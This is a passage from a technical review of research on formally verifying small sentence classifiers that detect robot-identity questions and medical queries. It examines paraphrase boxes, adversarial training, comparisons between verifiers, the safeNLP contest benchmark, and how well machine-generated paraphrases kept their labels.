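2. It embeds the originals and the copies with Sentence-BERT, which gives 384 numbers for each. Users can substitute another encoder.
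3. It rotates the embeddings.
4. It reduces the number of dimensions.
5. It draws the regions. The library can make the shrunk and clustered boxes of 2022, a paraphrase box for each sentence, or ε-cubes for comparison.
6. It trains the classifier on the original data, on the data plus the altered copies, or by adversarial training inside the chosen regions.
7. It writes the network and the regions to files in two standard formats. ONNX stores the network. VNN-LIB states the bounds on the inputs and the condition on the outputs.

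The last step lets any tool in the annual verification contest attempt the problems. The contest's language benchmark, safeNLP, comes from this pipeline and uses both the identity questions and the medical queries. But in their 2026 report, Ladner and colleagues still find no agreement on benchmarks for verifying language systems.

### What the cut from 384 numbers to 30 discards

Rotating the embeddings loses nothing, because turning them back restores the original numbers. Reducing them cannot be undone. The library uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The group keeps the first 30 directions. If x is an embedding, μ the average embedding, and W a table whose 30 columns are those directions, the classifier receives

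z = Wᵀ(x − μ).

The classifier cannot distinguish two sentences with the same z, however much they differ in the other 354 directions. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.40, 0.03) and "Do you own a robot?" at (0.40, −0.03). If most of the variation in the dataset lay along the first coordinate, the reduction would keep only that one and turn both sentences into 0.40, and no amount of training could teach the classifier to tell them apart.

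The method chooses the directions along which the sentences vary most and ignores the labels, so it may discard a direction that separates an identity question from a similar harmless remark. The average loss of accuracy seems small. The networks with 384 inputs were 95–96% accurate on the identity test set, while Casadio and colleagues report 93.6% for the ordinary network with 30 inputs in the main study. That network also had one hidden layer instead of two, which may explain part of the difference. But rare pairs of sentences that the reduction merges would have little effect on average accuracy.

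The reduction also changes which sentences a proof covers. A box in 30 dimensions corresponds to a region of the original space that is bounded in 30 directions and unbounded in the other 354, so the proof applies to every sentence whose 30 numbers fall within the bounds. These can include more paraphrases, as the designer wants, but also unrelated sentences that a box in the full embedding space would have excluded. The proof is useful only if the deployed chatbot applies exactly the same reduction to every message.

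### The percentages of 2023

The published results for R-U-A-Robot use three sets of regions, each with one region per positive sentence: boxes drawn from character edits, boxes drawn from word edits, and ε-cubes with ε = 0.05. They exclude machine-written rephrasings. Each cell gives the percentage of regions that ERAN proved, followed by the percentage that Marabou proved.

| Training of the classifier | ε-cubes | Character boxes | Word boxes |
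|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 / 1.79 | 0.87 / 4.88 | 1.80 / 11.69 |
| Adversarial, on ε-cubes | 0.12 / 18.46 | 4.18 / 21.99 | 10.16 / 41.93 |
| Adversarial, on character boxes | 0.00 / 7.37 | 4.43 / 30.41 | 8.97 / 41.93 |
| Adversarial, on word boxes | 0.04 / 12.17 | 4.05 / 25.82 | 10.75 / 45.12 |

The best result was 45.12%, or about 1,500 of 3,400 boxes proved. Casadio and colleagues give only summary figures for the medical queries. Verifiability rose from at most 65% under ordinary training to 83% under adversarial training.

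This is a big improvement on the two boxes verified in 2022, but the task had become much easier. Most of the boxes the group tried to verify in 2022 spanned many different ways of asking a question. Each 2023 box surrounded one sentence and a few small edits of it, much like the two that had succeeded the year before.

The results also depended on the verifier. For the same network, ERAN verified 10.75% of the word boxes and Marabou verified 45.12% of the same boxes. So in at least a third of the boxes, the classifier was correct at every point but ERAN could not prove it. The group used only ERAN in 2022, so ERAN's loose bounds may have caused some of that year's failures. But the 2022 boxes were far larger, and a complete verifier might have found real counterexamples in them.

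### Whether the proved boxes held any new sentences

Casadio and colleagues made a good argument against tiny ε-cubes. If a cube contains only the sentence at its centre, verifying the cube gives no more assurance than running the classifier on that sentence. The same argument applies to their own word boxes. A box always contains the seven sentences used to construct it, but anyone can run the classifier on those directly, so verifying the box is useful only if it also contains other sentences.

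The group had not shown that any region it had verified contained unseen sentences. In 2022 it counted the unseen test questions inside the large boxes, but ERAN could not verify those boxes. In 2023 it verified many small boxes but did not count the new sentences in them. It conjectured that shapes around several related sentences would have a good chance of containing unseen ones.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the proofs' coverage was. Suppose a new paraphrase and the seven sentences used to draw a box are all random draws from the same pool. In any one dimension, the new paraphrase has a 2 in 8 chance of being the smallest or largest of the eight, so it falls within the bounds with probability 0.75. To land in the box, it must fall within the bounds in all 30 dimensions. The chance of that is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600, if the dimensions vary independently, and 75% if they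 all rise and fall together. Real embeddings are somewhere in between, and a paraphrase that misses its own box might still land in one drawn around another question.

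## How training and the choice of verifier changed the results

With ordinary training, Marabou verified fewer than 12% of the paraphrase boxes of any type for identity questions, and 61% to 67% of those for medical queries. Casadio and colleagues then kept the boxes fixed and changed the training method and the verifier. Both changes can raise verifiability, but neither affects generalisability.

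### Training on the worst point in a box

The group's adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of searching for inputs that a network gets wrong. The search starts at a point x(0) in the box and repeats the step

x(t+1) = proj[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), c))].

The loss L grows as the classifier becomes less likely to choose the correct class c. The gradient ∇L measures how a small change in each coordinate affects the loss. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and moves each coordinate by a fixed step γ in the direction that raises the loss. If a coordinate leaves the box, proj sets it to the bound it crossed. After a set number of steps, training adds the loss at the final point to the loss on the original data and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

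Classifier B from the two-dimensional example shows how this works. Its score is 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.05, and the box is [0.2, 0.3] × [0.4, 0.6]. The score falls when x₁ goes down or x₂ goes up, so the search lowers x₁ and raises x₂. In this example it starts at the paraphrase (0.3, 0.4) and moves a quarter of the box's side at each step, which is 0.025 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂. The score goes from 0.45 to 0.325, 0.20, 0.075 and finally −0.05 at the corner (0.2, 0.6). A fifth step would leave the box, and the projection would return it to the same corner. Training on that corner raises its score, for instance by raising the constant −0.05. But raising the constant also raises the score of every other sentence, including harmless ones that were just below zero.

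In standard PGD, the region is an ε-cube and the step size γ is a single number. Paraphrase boxes, however, can be much wider in some dimensions than in others. A step size that suits a side of length 0.2 would overshoot a side of length 0.002, and with one small enough for the short side, it would take hundreds of steps to cross the long one. Casadio and colleagues therefore made γ a vector, with a separate step size for each dimension.

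PGD always reaches the worst corner of the box when the score is linear. With ReLU units it can get stuck before reaching the worst point, so the box may still contain an error even if PGD finds none. The verifier still has to prove that there are no errors after training.

### Adding the perturbed sentences to the training data

The simpler alternative is data augmentation, which adds the altered sentences to the training set with the same labels as the originals. The group added five character-edited copies of each positive sentence, or six word-edited ones. For the medical queries, it replaced the word edits with five rewrites by Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned to produce variations on a sentence.

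Augmentation trains the network on the kinds of sentences that define the boxes, but not on the boxes' empty corners. Classifier B already gets all three paraphrases right, and adding them to its training data would give it no examples from the corner where it fails.

The table gives Marabou's results for the medical queries. "Repetition boxes" surround a sentence and copies of it with a doubled letter, as in "Arre you a robot?" "Character boxes" surround a sentence and copies made with a mix of all five kinds of character edit. The ε-cubes have ε = 0.05.

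| Training | Test accuracy | ε-cubes proved | Character boxes proved | Repetition boxes proved | Polyjuice boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 37.96% | 64.03% | 66.83% | 61.57% |
| Character-edited copies added | 93.46% | 1.14% | 37.05% | 42.47% | 49.65% |
| Polyjuice copies added | 93.19% | 5.77% | 39.00% | 44.22% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, on ε-cubes | 95.04% | 62.57% | 79.32% | 80.21% | 66.22% |
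| Adversarial, on character boxes | 95.09% | 51.70% | 77.59% | 77.98% | 76.58% |
| Adversarial, on Polyjuice boxes | 93.49% | 57.45% | 81.94% | 83.48% | 82.24% |

Augmentation made the medical classifier much harder to verify while lowering its test accuracy by only about one point. Adding Polyjuice sentences even lowered verifiability on the Polyjuice boxes, from 61.57% to 38.22%, possibly because only the positive sentences got extra copies, which left the few negative ones surrounded by many positives. To still classify those negatives correctly, a network may need scores that change steeply over short distances, and a box is more likely to fail verification there.

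Augmentation increased verifiability in some results, although Casadio and colleagues say that it has the opposite effect. For identity questions, Marabou proved 8.49% of the character boxes after augmentation with character edits, up from 4.88%, and 13.90% of the word boxes, up from 11.69%. Its figures for the same network also rose on every other type of paraphrase box. ERAN's figures for that network fell, so the direction of the effect on this dataset depends on the verifier.

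Adversarial training had a clearer benefit. The best result for identity questions was 45.87% (roughly 1,560 of 3,400 boxes), up from 9.46% with ordinary training. The best medical result was 83.48% (roughly 826 of 989), up from 66.83%. Both were on repetition boxes. Both networks lost only about one point of test accuracy, but the kinds of error can change even when accuracy barely does. In a separate set of experiments, the group found that adversarial training considerably reduced the identity classifier's precision.

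Both best figures come from a narrow type of box. The best identity result for the character boxes, which mix all the edits, was 30.41%.

The lower figures for identity questions are probably related to the negative examples, many of which share words with the positive questions. A class boundary that passes close to the positive sentences will cut through more of the boxes around them.

The group also verified the networks on the same boxes it had used to train them. Each proof holds regardless of how the network was trained, but 45.87% and 83.48% don't estimate how often a proof would succeed on a box drawn around a new question. To estimate that, the group would have had to verify boxes built around sentences it had left out of training.

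### Large boxes stayed out of reach

Adversarial training did little to make the large boxes verifiable. Casadio and colleagues trained networks on one shrunk box around the whole positive class, and on sets of 50 to 250 boxes around clusters of sentences. ERAN still could not prove the single box for either dataset, and it proved at most 6% of the boxes in any set of clusters, for medical queries. The networks still classified well, and on identity questions some had slightly higher test accuracy than the ordinary network (up to 94.45%, compared with 93.57%).

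Some of these boxes may be impossible to verify if the classifier is accurate. Shrinking moves a side only just past an unwanted sentence, so slightly altered versions of that sentence can remain inside. If the network classifies those correctly, the box contains two classes and no verifier can prove that it contains only one. Casadio and colleagues point this out and suggest looking for a better way to shrink large boxes.

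### Whether knowing the paraphrases was what helped

In the introduction to the journal version, Casadio and colleagues conclude that robust training works mainly because of the knowledge of paraphrases built into the boxes. They favor this over two other explanations: that extra examples improve the decision boundary in general, and that training on worst-case points helps wherever those points come from.

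The medical results on augmentation are good evidence against the first explanation. The second is harder to rule out. The networks trained on plain ε-cubes are the best test of it, because an ε-cube contains no information about language. On medical character boxes, verifiability was 64.03% after ordinary training, 79.32% after training on ε-cubes, and 81.94% after training on Polyjuice boxes. Training on ε-cubes therefore achieved about 85% of the gain from Polyjuice training without using any paraphrases. On all six types of box made from character edits, the Polyjuice and ε-cube networks differed by two to four percentage points.

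The network trained on character boxes also did slightly worse on all six of those types than the one trained on ε-cubes, so training on boxes built from specific typos gave no advantage on this dataset. These differences are small, and some could be noise. Casadio and colleagues report the spread over five training runs for accuracy but not for verifiability.

The results for identity questions fit the group's explanation better. Under Marabou, training on character boxes beat ε-cube training by 8 to 13 points on every type of character-edit box. But ε-cube training alone gave about two thirds of the gain on the mixed character boxes, and on word boxes it came within about three points of training on word boxes.

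The medical Polyjuice boxes provide the strongest evidence for the value of paraphrases. Marabou proved 82.24% of them for the network trained on those boxes and only 66.22% for the one trained on ε-cubes. Box size could explain part of this gap. The average Polyjuice box has about 200 times the volume of an ε-cube, although in 30 dimensions that takes only a 19% increase in the length of each side. Casadio and colleagues did not train on cubes enlarged to the same volume. But the network trained on character boxes, which have about the same average volume as the cubes, reached 76.58% on the Polyjuice boxes, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training seems to work better when the box extends in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence.

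Under ERAN, by contrast, the ε-cube network had the highest verifiability of all the trained medical networks on every type of region. Even on Polyjuice boxes, it reached 59.76%, compared with 57.36% for the network trained on those boxes. Training on ε-cubes penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, which may make the network easier to verify with loose bounds, even if it makes more real mistakes inside the paraphrase boxes.

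Marabou's 66.22% is also hard to interpret. For the ε-cube network, Marabou proved 28 percentage points more than ERAN on character boxes, but only 6 points more on Polyjuice boxes. Many of those Polyjuice boxes may contain errors. Marabou may also have failed to decide some of them, in which case the advantage of paraphrase training is smaller than it looks. A stronger verifier could help settle this, but the group used its strongest one only on the network trained with Polyjuice boxes.

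Training on worst-case points seems to account for most of the improvement. Paraphrases also help, particularly for identity questions and machine-written rewrites, but saying they play a "key role" is too strong. Casadio and colleagues partly concede this in their discussion of the results, saying that no single kind of region is best and that ε-cubes sometimes beat the more precise boxes.

### Four verifiers on one classifier

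Casadio and colleagues compared four verifiers on the medical network trained on Polyjuice boxes, testing each on the 989 Polyjuice boxes. They chose αβ-CROWN because it had won the 2024 verification contest, and CORA because it accepts zonotopes as well as boxes.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Proved | Approximate number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | box | 88.41% | 874 |
| Marabou | box | 82.24% | 813 |
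| ERAN | box | 57.36% | 567 |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.73% | 551 |
| CORA | box | 29.10% | 288 |

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It contains every point

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, with each λ between −1 and 1.

In a plane, a zonotope with two generators is a rectangle if the generators lie along the axes and a parallelogram if they are slanted. A parallelogram can follow a diagonal row of sentences without including the empty corners that a rectangle would. CORA verified almost twice as many zonotopes as boxes, but the two shapes cover different regions, so proofs about them do not guarantee the same thing. Casadio and colleagues caution against comparing the shapes directly, and they expect that Marabou and αβ-CROWN would also verify more regions if they accepted zonotopes.

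αβ-CROWN begins with straight-line bounds, as ERAN does. If a ReLU unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit's output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, and αβ-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. If the bound is still too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases, as Marabou does. For small networks it can also hand the problem to an optimisation program that handles the yes-or-no choice at each ReLU exactly.

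Straight-line bounds were good enough in the earlier example with two hidden units because the upper lines give the exact minimum score. In that example, the score was 0.08 minus both units, and x ran from 0.2 to 0.3. Each unit's input runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so the two upper lines are 0.5(x − 0.25) + 0.025 and 0.5(0.25 − x) + 0.025. Adding them cancels the x terms and leaves 0.05, so the score is at least 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, which is the true minimum.

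On these boxes, αβ-CROWN did six points better than Marabou, which contradicts the study's earlier claim that complete methods like Marabou achieve higher verifiability.

### What an unproved box can mean

The comparison uses the same boxes and classifier throughout, so the number of boxes that actually contain no error does not depend on the verifier. If the proofs are sound, at least 874 of the 989 boxes contain no error, and any lower figure partly reflects the verifier's limits.

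A box can remain unproved because it contains a counterexample, because the verifier's bounds are too loose, or because a complete verifier reaches its time limit before making all the splits it needs.

The table gives a minimum for how many boxes each tool failed to prove even though they contain no counterexample. αβ-CROWN left 115 boxes unproved, so at least 61 of the roughly 176 that Marabou left unproved contain no counterexample. Since Marabou is complete, it must have stopped before reaching a decision on those. The minimum is 307 out of about 422 for ERAN and 586 out of 701 for CORA with boxes. The 115 boxes that αβ-CROWN left unproved may contain counterexamples, may have needed more time, or may be a mixture of the two, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

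A designer could sort the unproved boxes with little computation by running PGD on each one. Any misclassified point the search found would be a real failure. The remaining boxes would be undecided, and the designer could give them more time or split them into smaller boxes. Several tools in the annual contest begin with a search like this. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs PGD first, then tries straight-line bounds with adjusted slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither works.

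Differences between verifiers also make it hard to compare verifiability across studies. If one study reports 57% with ERAN and another reports 88% with αβ-CROWN, their classifiers could still be equally reliable.

### The safeNLP benchmark

Since 2024, developers have been able to test their verifiers on these classifiers through safeNLP, a contest benchmark made from the two datasets. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a sentence-classification task with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, one of the smallest in the contest. It was in the regular track, which is for benchmarks that at least half the participants vote to include. Seven of the eight tools entered it. In the contest overall, αβ-CROWN came first, Marabou third and CORA seventh.

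In the 2026 contest, safeNLP had 1,080 problems, almost a third of the 3,373 in the regular track. The time limits for those problems add up to six hours, an average of 20 seconds each. That is very little time for a problem that needs many splits, so a tool might solve some of the problems it missed if the limit were longer. Despite its size, safeNLP has no extra weight in the ranking, because the organisers scale the best score on each benchmark to 100 before adding up the scores.

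All thirteen tools in the 2026 contest entered safeNLP, but ERAN and Marabou did not take part that year. αβ-CROWN again came first in the overall ranking, announced in July 2026, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. The ranking covers all the benchmarks, most of which use much larger networks, so it is only a rough guide to which tool is best for a small text classifier. The updated 2026 version of CORA splits both the inputs and the hidden units into cases, so it might well prove more than 29.10% of the Polyjuice boxes.

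A high score on safeNLP would be little evidence that the chatbot classifiers are reliable. A counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so a tool could get full marks on a classifier that fails in every box and therefore has zero verifiability. The contest measures how many questions a tool can decide, but a chatbot designer also needs to know how often the answer was "holds".

The designer also needs to know what a "holds" result means for a particular tool. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples points in the box, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports "holds" if none of the outputs it found breaks the property. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound because the search could miss an error, so they are closer to thorough testing than to proof. A mistake in a verifier's code could also produce a false proof. This is a concern for Vibecheck, which came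 second and was built in two months with an AI coding assistant, but it applies to verifiers written by people too.

The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, because of rounding. Earlier contests accepted points outside the box if they were within a fixed tolerance. This effectively enlarged the box, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another got credit for a counterexample to the enlarged version. Under the new rule, the point must lie exactly within the stated bounds. If the network's output there misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a point very close to the boundary can still change class depending on the software that runs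 the network.

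## Whether the machine-made paraphrases kept their meaning

A paraphrase box is defined by the sentences used to build it, so a paraphrase that has lost the original meaning puts a sentence of the wrong kind inside the box. It can also enlarge the box, which makes the proof harder.

Casadio and colleagues therefore asked two people to judge a sample of the altered sentences and ran the full set through an automatic filter.

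### Typos, word edits and rephrasings

Typos are the mildest alteration. The program that makes them changes only words of three or more letters, and when it replaces a letter, it uses one next to it on the keyboard. The group left out capitalisation changes because they don't affect the embedding.

Word edits can change the meaning more. An identity question should still trigger disclosure after a negation is added, but the same edit turns the medical query "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". The group therefore didn't add negations to the medical queries. It also didn't change their tense or number, partly because some have no verb ("peritonsillar abscess drainage aftercare.. please help").

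Neither kind of edit produces a really new way of asking a question, so the group also used language models to rephrase the sentences. They used Polyjuice in the training experiments and Vicuna-13B, with the prompt "Rephrase this sentence 5 times", in a separate set. Each box in that separate set is built from the original sentence, five versions with typos, six with word edits and up to five of Vicuna's rephrasings.

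The prompt included no instruction to preserve meaning, and Vicuna's paraphrases often changed it. One user had asked why they got a bad headache when they didn't eat enough. Vicuna's versions included "Headaches can be triggered by low blood sugar caused by skipping meals", followed by a request to explain why. Three of the five versions mention low blood sugar, which the user had not, and all five drop the "I", so a personal complaint becomes a general-knowledge question. Vicuna also rewrote "Where did my period go??" literally, as "I seem to have misplaced my period", and "Hair loss!" as "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!".

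Casadio and colleagues offer "How many years will I be contagious?" as an ordinary rephrasing of "How long will I be contagious?", but it subtly changes the meaning by implying an illness that lasts for years.

All of these sentences are still recognisably medical. Paraphrasing is more likely to change the meaning of identity questions, because one word can decide the label. One question in the dataset is whether a computer's having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". Vicuna changed this to "make it a machine or a person". Without "you", the question is about computers in general, and a chatbot that replied that it is a machine would not be answering it.

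### What two annotators thought of 290 pairs

The group sampled 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, 160 from the identity data and 130 from the medical data. In each set, Vicuna had written 50 of the altered sentences, and the rest contained typos or word edits, ten of each type. Two annotators rated every pair for similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and for grammar from 1 to 3. They also marked whether the positive label was still correct, with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

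| Altered sentences | Number | Annotator 1: label wrong / unsure | Annotator 2: label wrong / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, typos and word edits | 110 | 0.9% / 10.9% | 4.5% / 10.0% |
| Identity, Vicuna | 50 | 20% / 2% | 24% / 6% |
| Medical, typos and word edits | 80 | 0% / 10% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 4% / 8% | 0% / 26% |

Casadio and colleagues highlight the label figures for typos and word edits of identity questions, where about 88% and 85% of labels were kept. For Vicuna's rephrasings of such questions, the annotators accepted 78% and 70%.

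The medical labels stayed correct more often, even though the rephrasings kept their meaning no better. The annotators put 26% and 30% of Vicuna's medical rephrasings in the lower half of the scale for meaning, but they hardly ever called the label wrong. The medical class is so broad that a question can gain a diagnosis or lose its urgency and still belong to it. Casadio and colleagues note that added content would have been a bigger problem if they had kept the corpus's risk levels.

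### How far the annotators agreed

The group measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in the scores into three parts and asks how much of it comes from real differences between the sentences:

ICC = V(sentences) / [V(sentences) + V(annotators) + V(remainder)].

V(annotators) is large if one annotator consistently scores higher than the other, and V(remainder) is large if their disagreements follow no regular pattern. The ICC is 1 if their scores are identical. If it is near 0, one annotator's score for a sentence can't be used to predict the other's.

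Casadio and colleagues class the annotators' agreement on labels as below satisfactory, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.39). Agreement on meaning was moderate, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69. The ICC for grammar was 0.43, partly because one annotator counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other didn't.

The ICC of 0.29 probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was. An ICC can be low because nearly every answer is the same. If two annotators each reject ten sentences out of 100, but never the same ones, they agree on 80 sentences and the ICC is slightly below zero. One annotator accepted 252 of the 290 labels and the other accepted 244, so at least 206 labels were accepted by both. The coding may also have lowered the figure. "Yes" was coded as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, so if the calculation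 used those numbers directly, it treated "yes" against "unsure" as a bigger disagreement than "yes" against "no".

Still, a low ICC means the results don't reliably show which sentences changed meaning. Of the 50 identity rephrasings, one annotator rejected ten and the other twelve. Both rejected the sentence about computers in general, but the published percentages are consistent with anywhere from one to ten shared rejections. The share rejected by at least one annotator could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 42%.

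### What so small a sample can show

A sample of fifty sentences gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. An observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and an observed rate of 24% with a true rate between about 14% and 37%. One annotator found no wrong labels among 50 medical rephrasings but was unsure about a quarter of them, and even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of 7%.

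Vicuna changed the labels of identity questions more often than the simple edits did, and for both annotators the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Doubtful original labels seem to account for the "unsure" answers more than for the rejections. The positive class includes the ambiguous remarks, so an annotator might reject a faithful paraphrase because its original label was doubtful. But the simple edits started from the same class of sentences, and the annotators rejected at most 5% of the edited versions.

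The question about computers and emotions may be an exception. Casadio and colleagues use it to show how a rephrasing can lose its label, but elsewhere in the study they list the same pair among the negative sentences. If the original was negative, Vicuna did not change its label. One such pair hardly affects the totals, but the sample may contain others.

If the annotators' rates are accurate and Vicuna's mistakes fell at random, between 67% and 75% of the boxes with five rephrasings of an identity question would include at least one with the wrong label. Mistakes probably cluster around the same awkward questions, which would lower the share, but not below the 20–24% error rate for single sentences. Embedding error, as Casadio and colleagues measure it, would not reveal these mislabelled sentences, because it counts only altered versions of negative sentences inside the boxes.

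The check did not cover Polyjuice. Casadio and colleagues call it a "general-purpose counterfactual generator", and its variations need not be paraphrases. Verifiers proved up to 88% of the Polyjuice boxes, but nobody has reported how many of the sentences used to build them kept their label. Labels are most likely to still be correct in the boxes made from doubled letters, which had the highest verifiability with Marabou but are the least likely to contain a new way of asking the question.

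### A filter that relies on the encoder

People can't check tens of thousands of sentences, so the group added an automatic test. The cosine similarity of two embeddings x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter keeps an altered sentence only if its similarity to the original exceeds 0.6. The table gives the percentage kept for positive sentences with each of the group's three encoders, named by their number of parameters.

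| Altered sentences | 22 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, typos | 87.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Identity, word edits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Identity, Vicuna | 67.0% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Medical, typos | 96.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Medical, word edits | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 92.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |

The filter rightly rejects Vicuna's identity rephrasings most often, but many of its individual decisions must be wrong. The smallest encoder kept 8,190 of the 12,223 rephrasings and the largest kept 10,024. Whether a sentence kept its meaning doesn't depend on the encoder, so one or the other was wrong about at least 1,800 sentences. The smallest encoder also rejected 12% of the typos, which users certainly make and which hardly ever change the label. Nearly all the word edits passed, including the negations. On the medical side, the filter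 kept over 90% of Vicuna's rephrasings, although annotators rated more than a quarter of them in the lower half of the scale for meaning. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings hardly match the filter's optimistic results.

(One result looks like a plain error. For negative identity sentences, all three encoders kept only about 12.5% of the word edits, against about 99% in every other group. Deleting or repeating a word can hardly affect the two classes so differently, so the program may have compared those edits with the wrong originals.)

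Using the encoder to check the rephrasings has a deeper problem. If the encoder wrongly places a bad rephrasing close to the original, the rephrasing gets a high similarity score and passes the filter.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the paraphrase at (0.2, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.97 to another true paraphrase at (0.3, 0.4) and 0.98 to the unrelated sentence at (0.28, 0.45). No threshold could remove the unrelated sentence and keep that paraphrase.

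The filter can remove sentences that the encoder has placed far from the original. This helps when they are bad rephrasings that would have stretched the box, but some are good rephrasings in unfamiliar words, and a box that covered them would have been more useful. In the *RealityTest* comparison described earlier, the average distance between two direct identity questions written by people corresponds to a similarity of only 0.22. Those people weren't rephrasing one another, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a threshold of 0.6 would reject many real ways of asking the same thing.

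The 0.6 threshold also needed testing against human judgement. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, used a threshold of 0.90 with a different encoder. They chose it after inspecting 100 pairs and finding that meaning often drifted below 0.85. Encoders spread sentences out differently, so 0.90 on theirs is not necessarily stricter than 0.6 on another. Casadio and colleagues could have used their own 290 annotated pairs to check 0.6 in the same way. Instead they judged the filter by the rise in verifiability that followed its use. This is weak support, because a smaller box is easier to verify whether or not the discarded sentences were bad paraphrases.

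### Word overlap

The group also compared Vicuna's rephrasings with the originals using ROUGE, a standard measure of shared words. ROUGE precision is the share of words, or sequences of words, in the rephrasing that also appear in the original. Among the rephrasings that passed the filter, a little over half the words in identity questions and just under half in medical ones also appeared in the original. For three-word sequences, the share was only about 20% in identity questions and 13% in medical ones.

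Casadio and colleagues also compare scores before and after filtering, and suggest that the filter removes rephrasings that copy long stretches of the original and add invented content. The comparison can't support this because the two sets of scores must come from different sentences or different calculations. With the largest encoder, the filter kept 82% of the identity rephrasings, with an average recall of 0.604. The average over all the identity rephrasings must therefore be at least 0.82 × 0.604, or about 0.50, but the reported figure is 0.281.

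Word overlap is a poor test of the label. In the rephrasing about computers and emotions, 10 of the 14 words come from the original, which is more than average.

### Whether current models would do better

Vicuna dates from 2023, and its prompt gave unusually little instruction. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also asked a model for five paraphrases, but told it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. Such instructions are easy to add and might have prevented some of Vicuna's failures.

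More recent results are better, though the tasks differ. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) used Claude to paraphrase 250 profiles made from people's tweets. GPT-4.1 judged the meaning intact in 97.6% of them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 92.0%. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword factual and mathematical questions. They kept a rewording only if the same model judged that both versions asked the same thing and a separate program found that each version implied the other. Five annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

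That range describes paraphrases that had already passed screening, and the result depends on which model does the screening. For one set of maths problems, Faghih and colleagues had an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question. Requiring GPT-5 to approve them also cut this to 7.30, while requiring GPT-5.4-mini instead cut it to 4.37. Either GPT-5.4-mini caught many faults that the others had missed, or it rejected good paraphrases.

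Machine paraphrasing can still change the meaning of medical text. For Sadanandan and Behzadan, GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each chest X-ray question. Another model checked whether each rewording would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray, and an average of 3.5 per question passed. The test rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retold 1,000 patient cases in different voices. A separate check required every original fact to appear, but one judge model found relevant additions in 22.6% of the retellings in a clinical voice and 85.9% of those that stressed money and work. The retellings about money and work invited extra detail, but the clinical figure is more troubling because it suggests that a newer model can add medical content much as Vicuna did with low blood sugar.

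Language models are imperfect judges too. *SPARTA* (2025) found that models often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they read like riddles. To rely less on one judge, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) required at least two of three separate models to find that the original and the reworded medical question implied each other.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the study closest to the chatbot filters, tests whether safety classifiers label paraphrases of a chatbot's answer the same way. It also uses a language model to check that each paraphrase kept its meaning. None of these studies measures how often paraphrasing by a current model turns an identity question into a different question.

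A better generator would probably fix part of the problem. If 5% of rephrasings had the wrong label and the mistakes fell at random, about 23% of boxes with five rephrasings would contain at least one mistake, instead of 67% to 75%. Screening by a model independent of the encoder would lower this further and avoid the circularity of the cosine filter. That model should judge whether the new sentence still asks if the listener is a machine, rather than whether the meaning is the same, because only the former matters for the boxes. It could do this using the R-U-A-Robot labelling guide. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" would pass this test, and the question about computers in general would fail.

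Even if the paraphrases were flawless, the encoder could still place an unrelated message inside a box drawn from them. Better paraphrases also might not cover many more of the questions people really ask. Strict instructions and strict judges favour safe rewordings, and Faghih and colleagues warn that their own validated paraphrases do not capture the full variety of real users' wording. Boxes drawn only from such paraphrases would contain fewer mistakes, but they could also be smaller and miss more of the unusual questions they were meant to cover.

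## The same method applied to filters for harmful prompts, 2025–2026

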